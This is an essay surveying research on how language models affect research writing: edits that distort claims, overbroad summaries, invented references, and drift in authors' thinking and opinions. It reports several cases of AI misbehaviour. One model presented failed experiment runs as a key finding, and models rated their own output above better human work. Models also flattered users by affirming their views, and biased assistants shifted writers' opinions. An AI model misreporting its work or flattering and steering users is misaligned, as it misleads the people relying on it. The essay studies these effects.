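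The study therefore gives authors no reason to expect a rejection because they used a model. It also missed people who heavily edited a model's text, since their abstracts would have looked human, and those are the authors defenders of machine drafting have in mind. It suggests that elaborate wording in an assisted paper is now a mild warning sign. It also reminds critics of machine prose that journals were publishing the more laborious papers when people wrote them all. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* hints at something similar, since its word-frequency method mistook some pre-ChatGPT review papers for machine text.

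### Deciding what to leave out

These measurements all used models from 2025 or earlier, or versions that have since been replaced. Newer models probably write better sentences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that testers find Claude Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable models, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the model. Padding is partly a failure to judge what matters, and the research group Epoch AI has tested recent models' ability to make that judgment by giving them its own staff's work.

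*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes what went wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but made a chart too crowded to communicate much, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Everything in the crowded chart may be accurate, but, as with a padded post, the reader still can't see the point.

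A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and tended to stick with their first attempts. Epoch's tasks include graphics as well as writing, so the results don't measure prose alone, but a researcher who gives a model her plots and asks for a draft depends on this kind of judgment.

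The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An author who asks a model whether her paragraph or its version is better may get the wrong answer. She would do better to ask a colleague, without saying who wrote which.

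## Do a model's edits and summaries change what the author meant?

LessWrong's moderators think a model's edits often change what the author meant, which is partly why they treat heavily edited posts like machine drafts. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, they explained that a model rephrases sentences, adds qualifiers and swaps words when it edits, and that this often changes the claims. Authors frequently wouldn't agree with the new claims, but they miss them because people tend not to read typical machine prose closely.

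Suppose an interpretability researcher has found a feature, meaning a pattern in a model's internal activity that she can switch off. She writes:

> In the smaller of our two models, switching off this feature usually stopped refusals on prompts under 200 words, which may mean the feature represents harmfulness.

She asks a model to edit the sentence for clarity, and it writes:

> Switching off this feature stops the model from refusing, which indicates that the feature represents harmfulness.

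This is easier to read, but it reports a different finding. It omits the restriction to the smaller model and short prompts, implies that the result occurs every time, and presents a guess about what the feature represents as a conclusion. The researcher may well approve the sentence because she knows the conditions and will supply them as she reads, but her readers can't.

If the edit is light, the author can see what was lost by comparing the two versions with the changes marked. Rereading only the new sentence won't help, because nothing in it looks wrong. If the model has rewritten the whole paragraph, the software marks nearly everything and she has to compare the claims herself. Searching both versions for words such as "may" and "usually" would turn up two of the losses but miss the conditions about the model and the prompts. It's safer to note before the edit which models and inputs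 each claim covers, how often the result held and how sure she is, then look for each item in the new version. She can also have a colleague read only the edited text and tell her where the result applies.

### Edits that should have left the meaning alone

A model can change a claim even when asked to fix the grammar. In an essay about self-driving cars, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready. It reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed, and dropped "perhaps".

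The example comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, which used essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021 and revised with comments from an expert. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments, then mapped the essays with software that places texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. Some of that movement is to be expected, because the expert had also commented on content and the map reflects style as well as meaning. The reversed sentence is clearer evidence that a model changed what the student meant. The researchers describe changed conclusions as frequent, but they base this on reading examples.

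In a separate trial, they asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who had a model write much of the text than among people who had no model. These heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone. They had chosen how much to use the model, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. (Whether a model also changes its users' opinions is a separate question.)

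Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether language models change how certain a scientific finding sounds. They had five models paraphrase 397 single-sentence findings and used another model to judge which version expressed more certainty. The five models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the sentences. The team also had them rewrite the findings as newspaper reports. Across the two tasks, three models made findings sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as less certain, while the other two did each about equally often.

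By the same measure, journalists also changed the certainty of these findings in 24% of their own reports, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. The comparison is loose because the journalists had other information and aims.

Most of the models in this study were small and cheap, but larger ones did only somewhat better. On the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 51% to 40%. It also removed most of the tendency to exaggerate, so the remaining errors included both overstatements and understatements.

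People often disagreed about which of two versions sounded more certain, so presumably many of these changes are slight. The model that Belem and colleagues used as a judge matched the average human verdict better than a typical person did. An author could therefore reasonably ask a second model to make the same comparison, though she shouldn't treat its answer as final.

Requests to make a text more persuasive are riskier, because the model may also strengthen the claims. Wu and colleagues told a model to make sentences more convincing to reviewers while preserving their meaning. Four researchers checked some of the rewrites and judged only 74.5% consistent with the original. In a preliminary test, *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked two models to make cautious paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". The models strengthened the claims or dropped hedges in all 45 cases. The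 paragraphs were invented, one of the models was the old GPT-4o mini, and the paper promotes a system for preventing such changes, so the result is weak evidence of the typical rate.

Language models may be removing hedges from research papers. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine learning and language processing abstracts fell 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. With 200-word abstracts, that is about one fewer hedge for every twelve abstracts. Authors may also have become bolder for other reasons, such as more competition for places at conferences.

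Errors can build up when an author repeatedly sends a document back to a model. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including programming and music notation. After 20 interactions, models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had damaged an average of 25% of a document's content, mostly through a few severe errors. Repeated edits may damage prose less than music notation. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase scientific sentences five times in a row, most of the change in how certain the sentences sounded came in the first rewrite.

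### Edits that add doubts

The moderators' complaint about added qualifiers fits a different kind of request. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They asked 12 models to revise each paragraph to hold up under peer review, as a researcher might before a conference deadline.

Recent GPT models added doubts and restrictions that had no basis in the paragraph. GPT-6 Astra did this most, toning down 38% of the authors' claims and retracting another 7.9% by stating that they didn't hold or that the authors hadn't shown them. Claude Opus 5.5 toned down 12% and retracted 0.4%. In one of the papers, readability scores confirmed that summaries from the journal eLife simplified the research more than others did. GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the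 degree of simplification".

Some of the changes that models make to an author's claims are warranted. Two PhD students read the full papers and checked 58 claims from rewrites in which GPT-6 Astra had tried to answer a reviewer's likely concerns. The model had changed 48 of the claims, and both students considered 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. They also checked 60 qualifiers that models had added, and both called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. An author who dislikes such an edit should first ask whether she had overclaimed, then delete any redundant qualifiers.

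When Liao and colleagues asked the 12 models only to polish a paragraph, none added unsupported doubts, but polishing could still strengthen claims. Together, the studies suggest that whether models strengthen or weaken claims depends heavily on the request. Models tend to strengthen claims when asked for compelling prose, and recent GPT models tend to weaken them when asked to prepare for criticism.

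Model reviewers seem to give higher scores to cautious text. Two models lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.8 points out of 10 when Liao and colleagues removed only the unsupported qualifiers from the rewrites. But four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's cautious rewrites harder to read than its polished versions. In another test, three GPT models reviewed a paragraph and then revised it themselves, retracting 11% to 25% of the authors' claims after one round. An author who keeps revising until a model raises no more objections may end up claiming less than she believes.

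### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A summary must leave things out, and the conditions on a claim are easy to drop. Researchers use models to summarize their own work for abstracts and other people's work for literature reviews. The EA Forum's team has also posted automatic summaries as comments under posts. Each has a one-sentence main point, a list of key points, and a note inviting readers to point out mistakes.

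One of these summaries made a small change that strengthened the author's claim. The author had written, in a post about chatbots, that a language model "doesn't clearly distinguish" the text it produces from the text a user types. The summary said that models "cannot" do so. A commenter had objected to the original claim because a model given a transcript can often pick out its own lines. The author replied that they meant only that the model processes both kinds of text in the same way. The word "cannot" makes readers more likely to misread the claim as the commenter did. The author can correct the summary in a reply, but only readers who reach the comments will see it.

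The largest test of such changes is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles. They then looked for three ways in which a summary could broaden a result:

- It could drop the limits on who or what the result covered, so that a finding about the patients in a trial became one about patients in general.
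- It could change "reduced" to "reduces", which extends the result beyond the study.
- It could turn a finding into a recommendation.

One trial, for example, found that a particular weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, but left out the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

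For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by experts who write for a digest of medical research. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times the odds for an expert's.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested models with and without an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, and found that the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries without the instruction and 80 with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with 31 broad summaries without the instruction and 24 with it.

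The loss of conditions, as in the diabetes example, carries over to alignment research much better than the exact rates do. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change of tense as broadening, and they didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Medical authors conventionally report results in the past tense, but machine learning papers often use the present, as in "our method outperforms the baseline". By this definition, 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals already contained a broad conclusion, so the models had little left to broaden.

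### Do newer models summarize better?

Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models they tested in March 2025 did worse than the older ones. They recommended Claude, whose summaries stayed closest to the originals. These models are now out of date. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with the leading models of late 2026, but two later studies give a partial answer.

Belem and colleagues extended their work on certainty to 500 academic abstracts. The five models they tested changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5's errors were the most one-sided, so the advice to trust Claude may no longer hold, at least for the smallest Claude model. The team hasn't yet checked this part of its method against human judgments.

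The more recent evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026). It tested three tools, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5, by having them review 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which review, gave the reviews average scores of 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy. This suggests that current models get most of the facts right.

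The tools were less reliable at judging how much the literature supports. They were instructed not to call anything a consensus unless the articles showed one, but one review claimed "absolute consensus", and an expert found all three reviews uncharacteristically confident about where the literature agreed. The tools also classed 40% to 79% of the articles that mention the plume only in passing as substantial discussions of it. A researcher who used them to write a related-work section could easily credit a dozen papers with studying something they mention once.

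Asking a model for quotations makes some of these errors easy to find. Al Kalbani and colleagues had each tool fill in a table with a supporting quotation and page number for every article, then checked the quotations with a simple program. All the quotations from the GPT and Claude tools were genuine. The Gemini tool had altered the wording of 7 out of 101, and its review attributed a referee's sentence about an article to the article itself. A genuine quotation doesn't prove that the summary has interpreted the article correctly, but it shows the author which passage she needs to read.

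### Invented references

Models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, and some of these references get past peer review. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Its program looked up each reference on the web and in scholarly databases, and staff checked those it couldn't find. They confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of the papers scanned, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analysed the results. Each paper had gone through three to five reviewers.

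*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three leading language-processing conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference. Most of these were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025, the last conference covered.

Manual checks are essential because a program can't easily tell an invented reference from one with a badly copied title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented, using a deliberately strict standard. At the one conference with complete data for 2025 and 2026, the count rose from 3 to 17.

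These shares of the literature are small and probably somewhat too low, since strict checks miss some cases. They also reflect carelessness more than how often models invent references, because authors who look up their references remove the invented ones before anyone can count them. Current tools that search the web may invent fewer. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no nonexistent articles in the searches and reviews they scored, though two search reports attached wrong titles to real articles. Conferences and arXiv can punish an author for an invented reference, but it is much harder to spot a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

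### The solar storms post

A model's mistakes can also reach readers when the references are real and a person has written the text. In *Solar Storms*, croissanthology (2026) warned that a severe solar storm could destroy many of the large transformers that power grids depend on, and recommended a device to protect them. The author had known almost nothing about the subject and thanked Claude Opus 4.6 for much of the research. Several AI fact-checkers checked the post, but no human expert did. The LessWrong moderator who featured it praised well-researched posts of this kind.

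Jeffrey Heninger, who has worked on fusion plasmas, criticised a generated diagram in the post and then sent the text to Jason Derr, an expert on plasmas in space. Heninger reported that the plasma physics was "mostly wrong". For example, the post said that only one working satellite could measure an approaching storm's magnetic field in time, when there are several, and it treated the field's direction as a 50/50 chance. But Heninger agreed with the main point that solar activity can seriously affect power grids.

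Commenters on *Solar Storms* disagreed about what its mistakes implied. Gwern thought that mistakes in the parts an amateur could check made the harder parts untrustworthy, and that correcting them one by one wouldn't fix the way the author had done the research. Gwern wanted the post off the front page until experts had approved it. A defender replied that the author had written nearly all the text and had relied on a model much as other authors rely on newspaper articles. Another reader answered that newspapers check facts and lose their reputation if they get them wrong, whereas nobody knows what kinds of errors to expect from a model. TsviBT's argument about testimony applies to this research too, because the author vouched for the post but couldn't vouch for its physics.

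The author added a warning at the top that included the words "LLM-use for much of the research". One reader pointed out that an expert who had used a model to fill in details could have written the same thing. The author explained that it was the other way round, regretted not asking experts first, and began contacting them. The author left the post up, thinking its core was sound.

The moderator who had featured the post responded to a complaint by saying that the optimal number of "misfired curations is probably not zero". The moderator suggested thinking harder about which subjects might contain errors that are hard to verify, and saying more clearly in those cases how much the moderator knew. A user proposed that LessWrong also run an AI fact-check before promoting a post, but the author pointed out that this post had already passed several.

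## Does handing over the writing weaken the author's thinking?

An author who catches every claim the model changed in its draft may still have lost something by not writing the draft herself. Critics of machine drafting worry about three different losses, often without distinguishing them. She may miss ideas that would have occurred to her while drafting, her ability to write and reason may decline over the years, or her opinions may drift towards the model's.

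Losing skill, missing an objection and adopting the model's view can each happen without the others. A researcher who lets a model draft a single post will lose little skill, but she may miss an objection that would have changed her conclusion. If she instead discusses the question with Claude and then writes the post herself, she stays in practice but may adopt Claude's view of what matters. So we can learn little about the other two effects from a study that finds one of them.

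### The case against even a suggested rewording

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT argues that people miss ideas when they hand over the writing: "Writing makes you think of more stuff." In TsviBT's experience, writing always prompts many new thoughts, and checking a text is very different from producing one.

For this reason, one LessWrong essayist accepts no prose from a model, not even an alternative wording for a sentence. The rule covers writing in which the author is still working out an idea, so it doesn't apply to work emails or translation. The essayist still uses models as a thesaurus and sometimes asks them for feedback.

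The argument builds on George Orwell's complaint about stock phrases. A writer who can't find the exact words for an idea settles for a common phrase that means roughly the same thing. One such substitution is harmless, but after a dozen she is making an argument she didn't intend. The essayist thinks machine prose has the same effect, because the writer believes she has only reworded a thought when she has replaced it. The essayist also objects to having a model expand bullet points, because a writer who turns them into prose herself almost always ends up with different and better ideas.

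An alignment researcher who hands over the writing could easily miss a gap in her argument. Suppose her outline contains the points "model behaved well in all our tests" and "oversight seems to be working". To write the sentence that joins them, she has to decide how the first supports the second, and she may realise that the model could have recognised the tests. If a language model expands the outline, it can join the points with "This suggests that" without her having to think about how they connect.

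The essayist also argues that writers develop judgment by choosing one wording over another thousands of times, and that people who let a model choose never acquire the judgment they would need to correct its drafts. In the essayist's view, recognising good prose isn't enough. For example, the essayist understands Russian but can't speak it, and the essayist's mother reads plenty of English literature and can tell good writing from bad, but can't bring her own emails up to that standard.

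### The sentence about waiting for a bus

A commenter on the essay sometimes asks a model for alternatives when they can't think how to fix a clumsy sentence. Before models, they would have left the sentence in. The commenter also thinks people learn from good examples, and recalls a school exercise in summarising an article in about 200 words. They had written 250 and insisted that nothing could be cut. The teacher crossed out the redundant words in a couple of sentences without explaining why, and the commenter then got the whole summary down to about 190.

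The essayist replied that learning from someone else's rewrite is like learning tennis by watching Roger Federer, because you see what he does but not what it is like to do it.

The commenter then gave the example of a draft about why waiting for a bus feels so long. It contained a sentence about how the brain can reuse the feedback machinery it applies to other tasks. The commenter thought the sentence needed more explanation and asked Claude for suggestions. Claude said that the sentence covered too much without enough preparation, and offered three longer versions. After reading them, the commenter considered explaining the brain's reward mechanisms properly, but decided that this would distract from the story and deleted the sentence.

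Both sides thought this supported them. The essayist pointed out that Claude was unlikely ever to suggest deleting the sentence, and that the author had found the solution by working out what the passage was for. The commenter answered that asking Claude had started that thinking, and that its suggestions were so poor that they showed the point was muddled.

The commenter is right that asking a model for wording needn't stop an author from thinking. But by the commenter's own account, Claude's most useful contribution was its diagnosis, which it could have given without suggesting replacement sentences. The suggestions were also bad enough to reject. If one had been passable, the commenter might well have pasted it in and kept a sentence the piece didn't need. As models write better, bad suggestions will less often lead authors to notice such sentences.

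The essayist conceded that examples can teach and that an absolute rule is hard on beginners. But for people who already publish online, the essayist estimated that using a model's prose prevents at least 90% of the improvement they could have made. Nobody in the discussion had evidence for such a figure.

### What ChatGPT users remembered of their essays

The best-known experiment on this question is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab. The researchers divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could use any website except language models, and the third had no tools. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question from a college admissions test, such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. They wore headsets that recorded their brains' electrical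 activity (EEG). Afterwards, the researchers interviewed them and asked them to quote a sentence from their essay.

The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals at different places on the scalp are linked. Its members also remembered the least about their essays. The table shows how many people in each group of 18 could not correctly quote their essay.

| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
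|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The drop from 18 to 4 is at least as interesting as the 18 that news reports tend to dwell on, because participants still had ChatGPT. By the second session, they knew the question was coming, and most of them managed to remember something. Authors who expect readers to question them about a machine draft may similarly pay much more attention to it, though remembering a sentence falls far short of being able to defend it.

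Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, doubt that the experiment shows what its title suggests. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. They also find the EEG statistics hard to assess, because the paper mentions up to 1,000 separate tests but doesn't make clear how these were chosen or how the results were corrected for the number of tests. Weaker connectivity might reflect a change of strategy or less motivation. The people who used a search engine also relied on outside help, yet they quoted their essays about as well as those who had no help.

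Their most useful criticism is that the measure, reciting a sentence, shows little about whether someone has understood an argument. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants to summarise their main arguments, which would have been much more informative, but did not report the answers.

The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that people pay less attention to text they didn't write, at least when they are in a hurry and have no stake in the result. It doesn't show that they missed ideas. Testing that would require comparing the arguments people have when they hand over their notes with those they come up with while drafting, and no study has done this with researchers writing up their own work.

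### Does the skill decline?

Kosmyna and colleagues introduced the term "cognitive debt" for the idea that saving mental effort now harms people's thinking later. Their evidence comes mainly from a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. In the earlier sessions, nine of them had always used ChatGPT and nine had always written without tools. In the fourth, the two groups swapped conditions, and everyone wrote about a topic they had already written about. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than the researchers expected from people with practice.

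The results on memory are confusing. In the detailed interview results, seven of the nine people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing without tools quoted their essays correctly, compared with only one of the nine who had switched to ChatGPT. But according to the paper's abstract, the second group had higher recall. Stanković and colleagues noticed a contradiction of this kind between the paper's results and its discussion. If the detailed figures are right, people remember what they write themselves even after three sessions with ChatGPT, which is evidence against lasting damage. However, only three of the nine former ChatGPT users recognised all three of their old topics, while everyone in the other group did. That suggests the former ChatGPT users had been less involved at the time, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at writing.

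Three 20-minute essays are far too few to show how years of letting a model write drafts would affect anyone's skill.

Better evidence of lasting harm comes from outside writing. *PAUSE* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI can easily answer, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. This was not a randomized experiment, and the students were practising set problems rather than writing. They probably did worse because they had skipped the practice, and a doctoral student who has never written a paper could skip practice in the same way. The danger seems smaller for someone who wrote thirty papers before ChatGPT existed, although skills can also fade through lack of use.

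Surveys are weaker evidence. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), based on a survey of 299 science and engineering students, suggests that students who repeatedly delegate a kind of thinking may get worse at it, which makes delegating more attractive the next time. The survey also found that students did not automatically become more reflective users as they advanced in their studies or gained experience with AI, which should worry supervisors who expect them to grow out of bad habits.

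A survey can only show how people describe their own effort. Someone who reports thinking less with ChatGPT may have spent less effort on formatting, or may have stopped checking the argument. If heavy users do worse on their own, they may have become heavy users because they were already struggling. To find out whether skill declines, researchers would have to test the same people without a model before and after a long period of use, and compare them with people who had kept writing by themselves.

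### Drifting towards the model's opinions

The evidence on opinions is much stronger, because several experiments have randomly assigned people to write with or without a model. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

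A follow-up published in March 2026 extended this to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, it involved more than 2,500 people, and those who wrote with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. About three quarters of them called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards helped.

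Science News and Scientific American report that opinions shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. An author's views could therefore still shift after reading every suggestion and rejecting them all, which makes the essayist's ban on asking for suggestions seem more reasonable.

A researcher who writes every word by hand is still exposed to a model's influence if she relies on it to tell her what the literature says. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,004 people in which just seeing an AI summary above or among their search results moved participants towards its position.

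For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, to find out how suggestions affect people who think they are in control. The assistant had offered text whenever they stopped typing for a couple of seconds, which is often when people are working out what to say next. One participant said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Participants began to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than what they thought, and many accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". After about four sentences, another stopped reading the suggestions to the end.

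Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 sessions. When people saw at least one suggestion about a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their final text were four times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the assistant continued whatever the person had typed, so somebody already writing about loneliness would see more suggestions about loneliness. The difference between assistants is more convincing evidence of an effect. People using the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people using the favourable assistant wrote more about connections around the world.

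The half-point shift is probably larger than anything an experienced alignment researcher would see in her own views after an afternoon of drafting. The assistants in the study were built to push one side and to interrupt, and the participants wrote short posts (the median in the sessions with AI was 112 words) on a subject that many of them may not have thought about much. A researcher who has spent five years on interpretability has firmer views, and an ordinary chat model isn't set up to argue against them.

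A weaker influence could still matter. Bhat and colleagues note that even a model that seems neutral must offer some examples and framings and leave out others. If most people in a small field discuss their drafts with the same two or three models, a slight bias toward certain threat models or research agendas would push them all in the same direction. The companies that train those models also have a stake in how some of the field's questions are answered, such as how dangerous current systems are. Nobody appears to have measured whether alignment researchers' opinions have shifted in this way.

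Models can also mislead authors by agreeing with them. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a study in which 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the agreeable answers more and often described such models as objective. Stafiniak similarly warned about Claude building a case for whatever its user would like to be true. A researcher with a favourite hypothesis may be more likely to have it reinforced this way than to adopt the model's opinion. Reinforcement is also harder to notice, since she only becomes surer of a view she already held.

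### Who goes first

Mor Naaman, who worked on the opinion experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so he at least knows the seed of the idea is his. This habit is easy to adopt and should help with missed ideas as well as opinions.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to come up with points supporting a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to write at least three points themselves before seeing it. Those who started by themselves averaged 5.6 points, compared with 3.9 for those who started with the model, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their points also overlapped less with GPT-4's, and they felt more ownership of the result (5.0 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale).

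Some of this follows from the study's design. Participants who wrote three points before seeing the model's suggestions couldn't copy them, so those points were bound to overlap less. Once the model appeared, these participants could only add to their lists, whereas the others could stop at three points. Those who wrote first also spent about two minutes longer on the task. The range of ideas within each person's list didn't differ significantly between the groups. A comment from one participant who started with GPT-4 may be more informative than the averages. The participant said the model's ideas were excellent and close to what they had already been thinking, which made it difficult to come up with anything more creative.

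Writing a draft before seeing the model's version doesn't protect an author's thinking if she then defers to the model. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. The task was far simpler than writing, but an author can give up her own wording in the same way.

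An author who keeps her own version as the text and asks a model for criticism has done the thinking that drafting requires, but if she gives that version to a model and approves what comes back, it has served mainly as a prompt. Mills's experience with the academic abstract suggests that writing a version matters more than writing it first. He had already seen Claude's version, but noticed its faults when he wrote his own.

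It is harder to tell whether Nanda's method weakens his thinking. He dictates a full draft before giving it to Gemini, so the opinions and most of the ideas come from him. But people can skip a step in an argument more easily when speaking than when writing, and writing out that step might have made them reconsider. No study seems to have compared dictating an argument with writing it.

### Would an expert notice?

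Requarth's column begins with a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals. She isn't worried about its influence because her mind is active and she doesn't feel bound by the comments. Requarth accepts that an expert can spot a suggestion that gets the science wrong, but noticing that her sense of the whole problem has shifted is a different ability. When a model's feedback identifies a weakness in a draft, she starts thinking about that weakness, even if she rejects the proposed solution. Feedback can therefore influence an author's thinking even when she only asks for criticism, which even opponents of machine drafting recommend.

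He supports this with research on other professions. Manipulated asking prices influenced estate agents as strongly as they influenced students, but the agents mostly denied it, while the students admitted it. In a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. Knowing how AI works may not help either. When people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission questions, those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

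None of these studies involved writing, and Requarth chose them to make a point. They undermine the neuroscientist's reason for feeling safe, but they don't show that she has been influenced. Requarth says nobody has followed scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts unnoticed, and he acknowledges that their training might make them more resistant than most people. The experiments on writing lasted minutes, or at most a few sessions over four months, and the participants were students or members of the public. Nobody knows whether an experienced alignment researcher who stops drafting her own papers will think less well in five years.

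The list of claims and confidence levels that helps an author check a model's edits will also show whether her opinion has changed, if she writes it before opening a model and again when the post is finished. A change may be an improvement, since the model may have found a real flaw, but she should be able to name the argument that changed her mind. If her confidence in a claim has risen from 70% to 85% and she can't say why, she has a reason to reread her first notes before publishing.
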